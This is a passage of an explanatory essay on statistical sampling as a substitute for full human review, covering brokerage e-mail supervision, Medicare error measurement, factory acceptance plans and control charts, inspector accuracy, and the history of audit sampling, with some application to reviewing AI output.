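# Statistical sampling as a replacement for full human review

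## What sampling can and cannot tell you about items nobody checked

Statistical sampling means examining part of a collection to judge the whole. Organisations adopt it when full review, in which a person examines every item before or after it takes effect, becomes too expensive. Manufacturers switched to sampling for telephone parts, auditors for ledger entries and mortgage firms for loan files, and companies are now doing the same for the output of AI systems. The mathematics is old and fairly simple. It works very well for some questions about the unchecked items but cannot be used to answer others.

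American stockbrokers' letters are a typical case. In the mid-1990s the New York Stock Exchange still required its member firms to review every letter to a customer before it went out. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which also regulated brokers, required firms to approve correspondence in writing but let them do so afterwards. After brokers and customers took up e-mail, NASD's regulatory arm proposed in April 1997 to allow "random spot-checking of e-mail logs" instead of a review of each item (Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change*, 1997). The SEC approved the change that December. In *Notice to Members 98-11*, NASD then told firms to review some of each broker's correspondence and to set their own minimum frequency, but named no percentage. It kept full review for incoming paper mail until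 it dropped that too in *Notice to Members 99-03*, which now carries the name of its successor, FINRA.

A supervisor who used to read every message must now draw conclusions about messages nobody at the firm has checked. How much she can conclude depends on what she wants the sample for.

### Three jobs for a sample

Telephone engineers drew up acceptance plans in the 1920s to help buyers decide whether to accept or reject a whole batch, called a lot. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies the same idea to AI answers. Experts grade the answers from a pilot, and the organisation uses their grades to choose a rule for releasing later answers without human review. The rule has to keep the error rate among released answers below a limit α, and the method has at most a probability δ of choosing a rule that breaks this limit. Among the rules that pass, the organisation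 chooses the one with the highest estimated share of automatic releases.

Deciding whether an error rate is above or below a limit takes fewer checks than estimating the rate itself. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues found that accepting or rejecting a batch of human-labelled training data for machine learning required checking up to 50% fewer items than estimating its error rate, with the same statistical guarantees. They also note that people who check labels mostly choose their sample sizes without justification.

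Someone who monitors a process over time wants to know about items that do not exist yet. Factory inspectors monitor production with control charts, plotting small, regular samples and looking for a shift. For this purpose, even a full review of existing items is only a sample. Deming (1941) observed in *Statistical Inference* that an engineer who tested all of last month's production would still have only a sample of what the same machines could make under the same conditions.

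The remaining use of sampling is to estimate an error rate. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare (the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people), does this every year for the claims that Medicare pays directly to doctors, hospitals and suppliers. CMS's *Improper Payment Measurement in the Medicare Fee-for-Service (FFS) Program* describes how nurses, doctors and coding specialists compare about 37,500 claims with the medical records behind them, and how CMS projects the results to all claims. Its contractors handle more than 1.1 billion claims a year, according to CMS's *What's a MAC*, so reviewers see roughly one in 30,000.

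### The chance of meeting a bad item

Suppose that a share p of all items is bad and that a reviewer picks one at random. The chance that it is good is 1 − p. If she picks n items independently, the chance that every one of them is good is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance that her sample contains at least one bad item, which is the detection probability, is what remains:

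1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 in 100 items has an error, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those errors. The chance is much lower for rarer errors.

| Error rate | 300 items checked | 3,000 items checked | 30,000 items checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

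If the error rate is ten times lower, a reviewer must check ten times as many items to have the same chance of finding a bad one. The formula assumes that the reviewer could pick the same item twice. Reviewers do not, so their chance is slightly higher than the formula gives when the sample is a large part of the whole. If ten items in 1,000 are bad, a check of 300 has a 97% chance of finding at least one, compared with 95% by the formula. With 100,000 items, the difference is too small to matter.

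A reviewer who checks a small sample often finds no errors, but can still put an upper bound on the error rate. After a clean sample of n items, that bound is about 3/n at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of a clean sample when the error rate is p, equal to 5% and solving for p. The result is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. A clean sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate of up to 1%, or as many as 1,000 bad items in a collection of 100,000.

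Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use the rule of three when they report a new operation as free of complications. They took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. They recommended it for more than 30 patients; below that, it slightly overstates the bound. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (2010) gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typing errors in 20 pages. By the rule, up to 15% of pages could still contain an error; the exact figure is 14%.

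### Why the size of the whole hardly matters

When a sample does contain errors, the reviewer can estimate the rate and attach a margin to it. A plan for checking AI-written entries in an Indonesian digital library, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Digital Inventory of Cultural Heritage & Traditional Knowledge* (2026), uses the standard formula for the number of items this takes:

n ≥ z²p(1 − p)/ε²

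Here ε is the margin of error and z is a constant that depends on the desired confidence level (1.96 for 95%). To estimate an error rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point, the library has to check about 1,500 entries. The formula doesn't include the total number of entries, so the required sample is practically the same for a library of fifty thousand entries as for one of fifty million.

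The margin of error depends mainly on how many items the reviewer checks, not on the size of the collection. Each random pick has a probability p of being a bad item, and p depends on the mix of good and bad items, whatever the collection's size. Checking more items shrinks the margin because good and bad luck average out over more picks. The collection's size, N, matters only through a correction factor, the square root of (N − n)/(N − 1), where n is the number of items checked. This factor stays close to 1 unless the reviewer checks a sizable part of the collection.

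The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cut Medicare's yearly sample from 50,000 claims to 37,500 to save money. CMS's *Improper Payment Rates and Additional Data* gives a 95% confidence interval for the error rate of 7.2% to 8.1% for 2024, with the larger sample, and 5.9% to 7.2% for 2025, with the smaller one. The cut alone should have widened the interval by about 15%, but it widened by more, presumably because payments and errors also vary from year to year. Even so, 37,500 claims were enough to estimate the error rate of a programme that spends $440 billion within a range of 1.3 percentage points.

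### Random and targeted samples

This arithmetic applies to a random sample, in which every item has a known chance of selection. Reviewers often prefer a targeted sample of items that look risky. NASD's guidance encouraged this by telling brokerage firms to consider each employee's history of complaints. A targeted sample usually finds more errors for the same effort, but reviewers can't simply apply its error rate to the items they didn't check.

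In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), a language model settled the reference answers for data taken from clinical trial documents, and two experts checked some of its decisions. They agreed with the model on 35 of the 40 items in which it had the lowest confidence and on all 24 items drawn at random from the rest. The paper concludes that the method is about as accurate as two people working independently by hand. The random sample is too small to support that conclusion. By the rule of three, 24 items without an error still allow an error rate of up to about 12%. The five errors among the low-confidence items suggest that the model's confidence helps locate errors, but they do not narrow the possible error rate for the items it was sure about.

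The two approaches can be combined. The Indonesian plan gives every entry some chance of selection, with a higher chance for low-confidence entries and those on sensitive subjects. Reviewers can correct for the unequal chances as long as they know what they are. An entry with a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts as ten entries in the final estimate, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as a thousand.

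### Sample size and sampling rate

Sample size is the number of items that reviewers examine, and the sampling rate is the share of all items that they examine. The two are easy to confuse. If the total number of items grows while the sample size stays the same, the sampling rate falls.

An office that can check 500 items a day samples 10% of its items when it handles 5,000 a day, but only 0.5% if volume grows to 100,000 and the staff stays the same. If 1% of items are bad, the margin of error on the daily estimate of that rate hardly changes, rising from about 0.83 percentage points either way to about 0.87. But the chance that someone checks any particular bad item falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 200.

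Nobody in the office decided to lower the sampling rate, and nobody there is likely to notice that it fell. The reviewers still find about five bad items a day, as they did before the growth, and they report the same error rate with the same precision. But the number of bad items that go out unchecked has risen from about 45 a day to about 995.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents a fall in human review at a software company whose management had asked for twice as much output with the help of AI. The number of proposed code changes grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% of changes to about 84%. Some of the fall in human review was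 deliberate, because the company began letting software approve changes late in the period, but each reviewer's load had also doubled, which made the earlier level of review hard to sustain. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but He and colleagues warn that reversals are a coarse measure and miss many defects. The human-reviewed changes were also not a random sample, so their quality is a poor guide to the quality of the others.

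### Measuring errors and removing them

Full review shows how many errors there are and gives someone the chance to fix each one. A sample can estimate the number of errors but leaves most of them unfixed. If 1,000 of 100,000 items are bad, reviewers who check a random 500 will find about five, though chance may make it one or ten. If they find and fix five, the other 995 bad items remain, however good the estimate.

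Medicare's contractors recover the overpayments found in the yearly sample. A claim with the same fault outside the sample stays paid unless some other check catches it. For 2025, HHS estimated improper payments at 6.55% of total payments, or $28.83 billion, and almost all of that money was in claims outside the sample.

A measurement can still reduce errors, but only if somebody acts on it. After finding defects in a few items, a buyer can return the whole batch, or a factory can stop the machine. CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* reports an improper payment rate of 24% for medical equipment and supplies but 3% for hospital inpatient stays, which shows Medicare officials where to tighten the rules. The overall rate has fallen since 2015, when it was 12.1%, although the yearly figures cannot show how much of the fall came from the measuring. If an organisation replaces full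 review with a sample and has no plan for a bad result, it stops correcting errors and only measures them.

### Five kinds of error

How much protection a sample gives depends on the kind of error. The easiest errors to handle are frequent and unrelated to one another, such as typing mistakes by many different clerks. The formulas above suit them well. A few hundred random items will reveal an error rate of 1% or more, and because no single mistake matters much, an organisation can often tolerate the ones it misses.

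A sample can easily miss rare errors, which matters when a single one can do serious harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes this problem for AI developers, who typically test a model on hundreds to thousands of queries and then release it to answer billions a day. A fault that appears once in a million answers has a 0.1% chance of showing up in a test of 1,000, but would appear about 1,000 times in every billion answers. Jones and colleagues partially solved this by measuring the probability of a harmful answer to each query, even when it was tiny, rather than recording only whether an answer was harmful. The highest probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could extrapolate to larger numbers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten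 of the true risk 86% of the time. This method does not work for loan files or invoices, because a reviewer can only pass or fail them and has no such probability to measure.

Clustered errors occur together because they share a cause. If 10,000 parts are packed evenly in 100 crates and every part in one crate is bad, the error rate is 1%. An inspector who takes 300 parts at random from all the crates has a 95% chance of finding a bad one. If he saves time by opening three crates and checking everything inside, he examines the same number of parts, but his chance drops to 3%. A manager who checks one day's work each month will likewise miss faults that all fall on another day. However, finding one clustered error helps locate the others.

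Random selection helps guard against people who hide errors, because they can't know which items to prepare in advance. A targeted sample loses its value once staff learn what draws attention. But a skilled deceiver can make a false item look legitimate even if it is selected. Medicare's reviewers, for example, work from records. They count a blood test as improper if the doctor's order is missing from the file, even when the laboratory has sent the results. A provider who invents a visit and writes a complete record for it may well pass. HHS cautions that its improper payment estimates "are not fraud estimates".

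The last kind of error is one that the reviewer cannot recognise, or one that is absent from the items she can pick. If she recognises only half of the bad items she sees, her estimate of the error rate will be half the true figure. When 1% of items are bad, her chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 drops from 95% to 78%. If she recognises none, a larger sample will not help. Auditors call this non-sampling risk, and distinguish it from sampling risk, which is the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample.

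*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gives an example of what review can miss. AI systems with opposing personas analysed the same data and reached opposing conclusions. An AI reviewer found no major errors of method in 137 of the 160 analyses, and it passed both camps at similar rates. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training agreed only weakly, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper treats the passing analyses as sound work that happened to diverge, so it may be too strong to call the divergence an error. Still, someone who read only one of these analyses would not learn that an equally defensible one reached the opposite conclusion, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time would have no reason to mention it.

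The pool left out the stockbrokers' messages. NASD had foreseen this risk in 1998 and expected firms to forbid customer correspondence through home computers or outside systems that they could not monitor. Employees, some of them senior, later discussed business on private messaging apps anyway. Their firms often kept no record, so a supervisor could have read every e-mail in the log without finding these messages. By August 2023 the SEC had brought 30 cases over such record-keeping failures and ordered more than $1.5 billion in penalties, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2023). Another round a year later added $392.75 million (Seward & Kissel, 2024).

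## Telephone factories and military supply: accepting a batch on a sample

Every part in a factory lot is within an inspector's reach, unlike the stockbrokers' private messages. The parts are also meant to be identical, and the inspector can usually tell a good one from a bad one by measuring it. Sampling works better under these conditions than under almost any others, and telephone engineers developed many of its methods in factories.

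At the start of the 20th century, Western Electric made equipment for AT&T, which was building a national telephone network. The company already inspected some products by sample, according to *Introduction Historical Background*, a textbook chapter on quality control. In 1924 the physicist Walter Shewhart began to study inspection records from the company's Hawthorne works. He found them of little use for predicting future output, and devised the control chart to track a process while it ran. His colleague Harold Dodge wondered how many parts an inspector had to examine to judge a lot, and worked on the answer with Harry Romig. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), Dodge and Romig offered buyers a "definite barrier" against defective material at the lowest inspection cost. Western Electric had been using their full tables for years when they were published in *Single Sampling and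 Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941).

The need to save money drove much of this. The American Society for Quality's *Harold F. Dodge* reprints Dodge's later recollection of "great pressures to save money and to make the quality control methods simple". But he and Romig wrote that a buyer who gives up full inspection also gives up the chance to assure himself that every piece is good. They warned that sampling might not suit characteristics vital to a product's working if a factory could feasibly check them on every piece.

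Before a factory replaced full inspection with sampling, its engineers were to study the results of past full inspections, ideally from at least 25 recent lots, to see how many defects were usual and how much the number varied. If quality was poor, the sampling plan would reject so many lots that it would save nothing.

### How an acceptance plan works

An acceptance plan needs two numbers, the sample size n and the acceptance number c. With n = 80 and c = 2, the inspector draws 80 parts at random from the lot and counts the defective ones. He accepts the lot if he finds two or fewer and otherwise rejects it.

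How often he accepts a lot depends on the share p of its parts that are defective. For a large lot, NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the chance of finding exactly d defective parts as

n! / (d!(n − d)!) × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d)

The chance of acceptance is the sum of this expression over every d from zero to c. If 1% of the parts are defective, the inspector has a 44.8% chance of finding none (0.99^80), a 36.2% chance of finding one (80 × 0.01 × 0.99^79) and a 14.4% chance of finding two (3,160 × 0.01² × 0.99^78, where 3,160 is the number of ways to choose two parts from 80). These add up to about 95%.

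The same calculation gives a 78% chance of acceptance for lots that are 2% defective, 57% at 3%, 37% at 4% and 23% at 5%. Engineers plot these values as the plan's operating characteristic curve. An ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the worst quality the buyer can tolerate, then drop straight to zero. A real curve falls gradually, and only a larger sample makes it steeper.

The slope leaves each side with a risk. The producer's risk is the chance that the buyer rejects a satisfactory lot, which is 5% here if satisfactory means 1% defective. The consumer's risk is the chance that the buyer accepts a lot just bad enough to be intolerable. If he sets that limit at 5% defective, his risk is 23%, well above the 10% that Dodge and Romig found most useful in practice. He could lower it to 10% by drawing 105 parts and keeping c at 2, but he would reject 9% of the lots that are only 1% defective.

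Dodge and Romig settled this trade-off by fixing the consumer's risk at 10% and choosing the plan with the least total inspection, counting both the samples and the full inspection of rejected lots. In one of their examples, a factory whose output is usually 0.45% defective supplies a lot of 1,000 parts to a buyer whose limit is 3%.

| Sample size n | Acceptance number c | Chance of accepting a usual lot | Average parts inspected per lot |
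|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 71% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 89% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 96% | 205 |
| 250 | 4 | 99% | 255 |
| 325 | 6 | nearly 100% | 325 |

All these plans protect the buyer equally well at his limit. The plan with the smallest sample requires the most inspection overall, because it sends more than a quarter of ordinary lots to full inspection. Even the plan that requires the least inspection checks about a fifth of all parts.

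An inspector can often save more by sampling in two stages. He takes a small first sample, accepts or rejects the batch if the result is clear, and draws a second sample only if it is not. Dodge and Romig put the saving at more than 10% in most practical cases and sometimes as much as 50%. They also noticed that people liked giving a batch a second chance.

### What happens to rejected lots

In the Bell plans, inspectors checked every remaining part of a rejected lot and repaired or replaced the defective ones. This let Dodge and Romig make a promise about the overall quality of the parts that left inspection, including those nobody had examined.

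Suppose that every lot arrives with a share p of defective parts. An accepted lot keeps nearly all of them, and a rejected lot, once fully inspected, has none. The average defective share after inspection is then

p × (chance of acceptance) × (N − n)/N

where N is the number of parts in the lot. The average number of parts inspected is n plus the chance of rejection times the remaining N − n. For the plan with n = 80 and c = 2, and lots of 10,000 parts, the results are as follows.

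| Defective on arrival | Lots accepted | Defective after inspection | Parts inspected per lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 0.9% | 540 |
| 2% | 78% | 1.6% | 2,220 |
| 3% | 57% | 1.7% | 4,360 |
| 4% | 37% | 1.5% | 6,280 |
| 5% | 23% | 1.1% | 7,710 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 9,890 |

The defect rate in outgoing lots peaks at an average of about 1.7%, when incoming lots are slightly under 3% defective. Beyond that point, the outgoing rate falls as incoming lots get worse, because inspectors reject so many lots and remove the defective items from them. Dodge and Romig introduced this maximum in 1927 and called it the average outgoing quality limit.

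The limit holds only if rejected lots are fully inspected. If lots arrive 5% defective and the factory uses the rejected ones anyway, its output is 5% defective and the sampling achieves almost nothing. A supplier can defeat the plan less visibly by resubmitting a rejected lot unchanged. A lot that is 5% defective has a 23% chance of passing on one attempt, but a 54% chance of passing within three.

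The factory must also have enough inspectors available when quality drops. If the share of defective parts rises from 1% to 5%, the number to inspect rises fourteenfold, to 7,710 per lot, and a factory that has dismissed its inspectors to save money cannot suddenly check that many. The limit is also an average over many lots, so a buyer can still receive a single lot that is 5% defective if it happens to pass.

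Dodge and Romig thought the cost of full inspection was useful because it gave managers a reason, "in a language well understood by all", to find and remove the cause of defects. In their experience, this worked so well that the long-run average of defective parts seldom exceeded half the promised limit.

### Ammunition and other things that tests destroy

Other manufacturers were slow to follow. By 1937 only about a dozen American mass-production industries were using statistical quality control in normal operation, according to *Introduction Historical Background*, partly because most engineers believed their own situation was different. British firms adopted statistical quality control faster and applied it to coal, textiles and spectacle glass.

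Sampling inspection spread among military suppliers during the Second World War. The US Army had used sampling at its Picatinny Arsenal as early as 1934, and in 1942 Dodge and Romig completed a set of inspection tables for Army Ordnance. Suppliers learned the methods in a national training programme, and Dodge taught at more than 30 conferences.

The Army sampled shells partly because an inspector can find out whether a shell explodes only by firing it, so testing every shell would leave none to deliver. Telephone makers mostly didn't have this problem. Vandenbemden (2024), in *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4*, traces the military standards to this need. Cost mattered for ammunition too, and a US Army design handbook, *Inspection Aspects of Artillery Ammunition Design*, lists it first among four reasons not to inspect everything.

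Tests that destroy the item also rule out the Bell remedy for a rejected lot, which was to inspect every item in it. A buyer of shells, for example, would have to fire the whole lot. Dodge and Romig had therefore limited their tables to tests that leave the part intact. The Army tables relied more on putting pressure on suppliers. They started from an acceptable quality level (AQL), the highest average defect rate that the buyer regards as satisfactory. A supplier who did worse faced stricter inspection and had to pay for many returned lots.

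The United States still checks its nuclear weapons with this kind of sampling. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers their non-nuclear parts, conducts 13 random system tests a year, according to NTI's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons*. The aim is 90% confidence of finding, within two years, any defect that affects 10% of the stockpile. By the detection formula, 26 tests have a 94% chance of finding such a defect, but only a 23% chance of finding one that affects 1% of the weapons.

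After the war the military tables became MIL-STD-105, which went through five editions, from 105A in 1950 to 105E in 1989. The American National Standards Institute adopted the fourth, 105D, in 1971, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it with minor changes in 1974, according to NIST. The Pentagon cancelled its own standard in 1995 and told its buyers to use the civilian version or a newer military one, MIL-STD-1916.

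The current international standard is ISO 2859-1. ISO published its third edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), in January 2026. The current civilian standard in the United States is ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, which dates from 2003. According to Vandenbemden's *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (2026), its sponsors reaffirmed it in 2018 and plan to revise it in light of the new ISO edition. These standards also apply outside factories. The plans in the last edition of MIL-STD-105, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), could also be used to check records and administrative procedures.

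### Rules for checking less and checking more

A buyer who has received good lots for months will want to inspect less. MIL-STD-105 allowed this, but only under rules that also specified when the reduced inspection had to end.

Inspection began at a normal level. The buyer had to move to tightened inspection as soon as he rejected two out of five or fewer consecutive lots, and could return to normal only after accepting five in a row. If he rejected five lots in total while on tightened inspection, he had to stop accepting lots by sample until the supplier had corrected the cause.

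A supplier could move from normal to reduced inspection after ten lots in a row were accepted, if their samples had few enough defects and production was steady. Even then, the reduction was optional. A single rejected lot or an interruption in production put the supplier back on normal inspection.

Suppose the AQL is 1% and the normal plan is n = 80, c = 2. A supplier who keeps to 1% has only about a 2% chance of two rejections in any given five lots. If tightened inspection keeps the 80 parts but lowers c to 1, the buyer accepts 81% of lots that are 1% defective, but only 30% at 3% and 9% at 5%, so a supplier whose quality has slipped that far soon has most of his lots rejected.

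Suppose reduced inspection takes a sample of 32 parts. A lot passes if the sample has no defects or one, and fails if it has three or more. Under an unusual provision of the standard, the buyer accepted a lot with two defects in the sample but returned to normal inspection for the next lot. If quality suddenly falls to 5% defective, the buyer will accept 79% of lots under reduced inspection, compared with 23% under normal inspection. But each lot also has a 48% chance of returning the buyer to normal inspection, so reduced inspection lasts about two more lots on average. If quality falls only to 3% defective, it lasts about four.

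In *Military Standard 105*, Cook compares these rules to an adaptive clinical trial, in which researchers may change course only by criteria they set in advance. He concedes that the rules waste information, because they rely mostly on whether a lot passed and ignore how many bad parts the inspector found. However, a procurement office can apply them without a statistician, and the people who would have to pay for more sampling do not decide when to raise the sampling rate.

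The 2026 ISO edition adds a lower level, called skip-lot inspection. After consistently good results, inspectors may sample only some lots, which they must choose at random, and skip the rest. Both the producer and the product must qualify first. ISO intends its rules for a continuing series of lots from one producer and one production process, because a good record is weak evidence about goods from a different source.

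### Shewhart's control chart

Shewhart reasoned that every process varies somewhat by chance, and that a manager who reacts to each small rise or fall will waste time. The manager needs a way to recognise variation that is too large to be due to chance, because it probably has a cause that someone can find and remove.

On a control chart, an inspector plots the error rate of each new sample against limits calculated from the process's usual rate. The limits normally lie three standard deviations above and below it. With a usual rate p and samples of n items, the upper limit is

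p + 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

An office that checks 200 random items a week and usually finds errors in 2% of them would have an upper limit of 0.02 + 3√(0.02 × 0.98/200), or just under 5%, so ten or more errors in a week's sample would set off an alarm. If the underlying error rate is still 2%, a false alarm happens about once every two and a half years.

A check that gives so few false alarms is also slow to detect a real rise in errors. If the true error rate doubles to 4%, the chance of an alarm in any one week is only about 28%. The office will take three to four weeks on average to notice, and about one time in four it will see no alarm in the first four weeks. If it processes 10,000 items a week, it will have sent out around 700 additional errors by the average time of the alarm. A jump to 6% is much easier to detect, with about a three in four chance of an alarm each week.

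With a larger sample of 800 items a week, the upper limit falls to about 3.5%, and the office has a 79% chance of catching the rise to 4% in the first week. Sampling more often also speeds detection. A factory that checks 200 parts every hour would notice the same doubling in three to four hours, which is one reason the method suited mass production.

Shop workers had to be able to use the chart, and Dodge recalled that they objected at once to calculating standard deviations. The engineers switched to the range, the difference between the largest and smallest measurements. They also recommended samples of five instead of four, because dividing by five is easier.

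### How many defects inspectors miss

The Bell calculations assume that an inspector never overlooks a defect. Dodge and Romig stated this assumption openly, but it was never true. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* puts the usual error rate of visual inspection at 20% to 30%, citing research from 1975. Only very simple accept-or-reject tasks come close to one error in 1,000. Missed defects are much more common than false alarms, yet engineers who design inspection procedures often assume that inspectors are perfectly accurate.

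In one of the more careful tests of visual inspection, reported in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See had 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons industry look for eight kinds of defect in 140 weapons parts. They caught 85% of the defective parts, not much better than the industry average of 80%. They also rejected 35% of the good ones, an unusually high share.

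*Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), an earlier presentation, describes the study's design. The parts were small foil tabs from components critical to detonation and safety. Inspectors needed at least a year's experience to take part and trained until they reached 90% accuracy. They judged 100 tabs, spending about a minute on each, and then 40 that a previous inspector had been unsure about. They had to explain their thinking aloud, which may have made them more careful than on an ordinary shift.

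In the preliminary results, accuracy ranged from about 10% for some types of defect to 90% for others. This range matters more than the average because it affects how much a second inspector helps. A second inspector will catch most of what the first missed if the misses are random, but will add little if both have trouble seeing the same kind of defect. If each has a 10% chance of spotting a defect, about eight in ten such defects will get past both. In the final analysis, sending doubtful parts to a second inspector was not an effective way to improve accuracy.

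Keller's *Solder Joint Failure Detection* (1989), which examined solder joints in missiles and commercial communication products, reported that visual inspection was neither effective nor efficient and that inspectors differed widely in their judgements. Scazzero and Longenecker's *The Illusion Of Quality* describes an experiment at an electronics company in which inspectors accepted a high proportion of electrical connections that they should have rejected. Choosing better inspectors is also hard. See and colleagues report that researchers who worked with more than 1,000 airport baggage screeners found no test or group of tests that explained more than 4% of the differences in their accuracy.

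These findings are the strongest argument that full review was never a perfect baseline. A lot of 10,000 parts that is 1% defective contains 100 bad ones, and an inspector who checks every part but misses one defect in five leaves 20. Full inspection therefore removes fewer defects than its defenders assume, but far more than the sampling plan with n = 80 and c = 2, which leaves about 95 on average.

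Imperfect inspectors also undermine the sampling plan. If they miss one defect in five, bad lots look better than they are and pass more often, and a rejected lot still contains a fifth of its defects after full inspection. When lots arrive 5% defective, these misses raise the defect rate of the output from 1.1% to about 2.5%. The plan can no longer guarantee the promised limit of 1.7%, or any other limit, because the worse the lots are on arrival, the more defects remain after full inspection.

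Sampling can keep an inspection short enough for inspectors to stay attentive. At a minute per part, inspecting all 10,000 parts takes 167 hours, while inspecting a sample of 80 takes 80 minutes. See and colleagues recommend limiting continuous visual inspection to two hours because attention fades after that. A factory could use some of the time saved to examine each sampled part more carefully or to test its inspectors. Deming urged such tests in *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972). He pointed out that any inspection result depends on the conditions of the inspection, and proposed records for measuring the inspector's influence.

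### Zero defects, process control and cameras

With an acceptance number of two (c = 2), an inspector can find two bad parts in a lot and still pass it. The Pentagon insisted that an acceptable quality level (AQL) gave contractors no right to supply any defective item, but a plan based on an AQL of 1% will routinely let such items through. This is a serious objection for a buyer whose product can kill someone.

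Some buyers accept a lot only if the sample contains no defects, as the Pentagon does in MIL-STD-1916. This avoids knowingly accepting a lot with bad parts, but by the rule of three, a sample of 80 good parts is still compatible with a defect rate of almost 4%. Zero-defect plans also reject many good lots unless the supplier's quality is excellent. A buyer who wants a 10% chance of accepting lots that are 6.5% defective can sample 80 parts and allow up to two defects, or sample 35 and allow none. The smaller sample is cheaper to inspect, but it rejects 30% of lots that are only 1% defective, compared with 5% for the larger one.

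Process control goes further by trying to prevent defects. Engineers Edge quotes the stated purpose of MIL-STD-1916, which is to encourage suppliers to submit "process control (prevention) procedures in place of prescribed sampling requirements". The standard's switching rules follow the same idea, since tightened inspection ends only after five lots have been accepted and the supplier has corrected the cause of the defects.

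At defect rates of around one in a million, an inspector would have to check millions of parts to be likely to find a bad one. See and colleagues argue that manufacturers at this level should watch for the conditions that precede defects. For instance, if the average diameter of a part has drifted towards the edge of its tolerance, bad parts will become more common even if nobody has found one yet.

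Cameras and sensors have made it practical to inspect every item again. Machines measure faster and more consistently than people, and in mass production they have taken over much of the repetitive work. Their errors are also consistent, so a camera that cannot recognise a certain scratch will miss it on every part. When See and colleagues wrote in 2017, the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes parts for nuclear weapons, had improved its inspection of flat surfaces with automated optical systems but did not yet trust them with three-dimensional shapes. People still supervised, watching the machine and perhaps spot-checking its decisions. See and colleagues warn that this passive role may make it even harder for supervisors to stay alert.

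## Company audits: from checking every voucher to testing a few dozen

Unlike a factory inspector, who measures the part itself, an auditor checking whether a customer really owes £1,000 usually relies on documents such as an order, an invoice or a delivery note. Staff at the audited company prepare many of these documents, and occasionally an employee tries to mislead the auditor. Auditors still moved from full review to sampling, as the telephone engineers had, but more slowly and often without the statistical calculations.

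### From every entry to test checks

Francis Pixley wrote in his 1881 textbook for British auditors that a thorough audit "should embrace an examination of all the transactions of a Company", and the wording was unchanged in the 1910 edition. In 1885 a judge said that an auditor had to verify every item by vouchers (the receipts and other papers behind an entry) or by other means before he passed it. From the start, however, the auditors of railways and other large companies could not check everything and tested only some of the entries. They were reluctant to admit this at a time when several audits had publicly failed.

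In 1895 the English Court of Appeal gave some legal protection to auditors who checked only a sample. The London and General Bank had paid dividends out of capital, and the official winding it up wanted one of its auditors, a Mr Theobald, to repay the money. Lord Justice Lindley held that an auditor must use reasonable care and skill but does not guarantee the accounts. Where nothing looks suspicious, he observed, people in business check "a few cases haphazard" and, if these are in order, trust the rest. Theobald lost for a reason unrelated to sampling. He had examined the bank's loans, found them in a very poor state and told the directors, but then certified a balance sheet that showed shareholders nearly £347,000 of loans and securities without a clear warning.

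A year later the same court excused the auditors of the Kingston Cotton Mill, whose manager had overstated its stock of cotton and yarn. They had accepted his certificate without checking the quantities. The court held that an auditor "is a watchdog not a bloodhound" and may believe trusted employees if he takes reasonable care (reprinted in Going Concern's *#TBT*). Chandler (1996) writes in *Lessons of auditors' responsibilities* that the two decisions appeared to settle what auditors had to do.

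The Supreme Court of Canada later applied the same reasoning to a cashier who had stolen from his employer for nearly six years. It found that the auditors had no duty to compare the details of the bank's daily deposit slips with his cash book, because nobody had suspected him. This rule is weak because a competent thief avoids raising suspicion.

American auditors turned from detailed audits to test audits around the start of the 20th century. Robert Montgomery, who wrote a leading American textbook, suggested testing all the items in a chosen period or all those above a certain amount, neither of which produces a random sample.

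The old audit lasted much longer in Britain. Matthews (2006), who drew on interviews and questionnaires as well as textbooks, found that auditors typically went on checking vouchers and additions until the 1960s, and also did a fair share of the client's bookkeeping. By then many clients had grown large and employed capable accountants. Auditors began to rely on samples and on the client's internal controls, which are routines for preventing mistakes, such as a second signature on every payment. Myers (1985) found a similar shift in successive editions of Montgomery's textbook, from tracing entries through the books to verifying controls. Relying on controls saves a great deal of staff time, because an auditor who trusts the second signature can check that it appears on a few dozen payments and then examine fewer of the payments themselves.

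### The rise and decline of statistical methods

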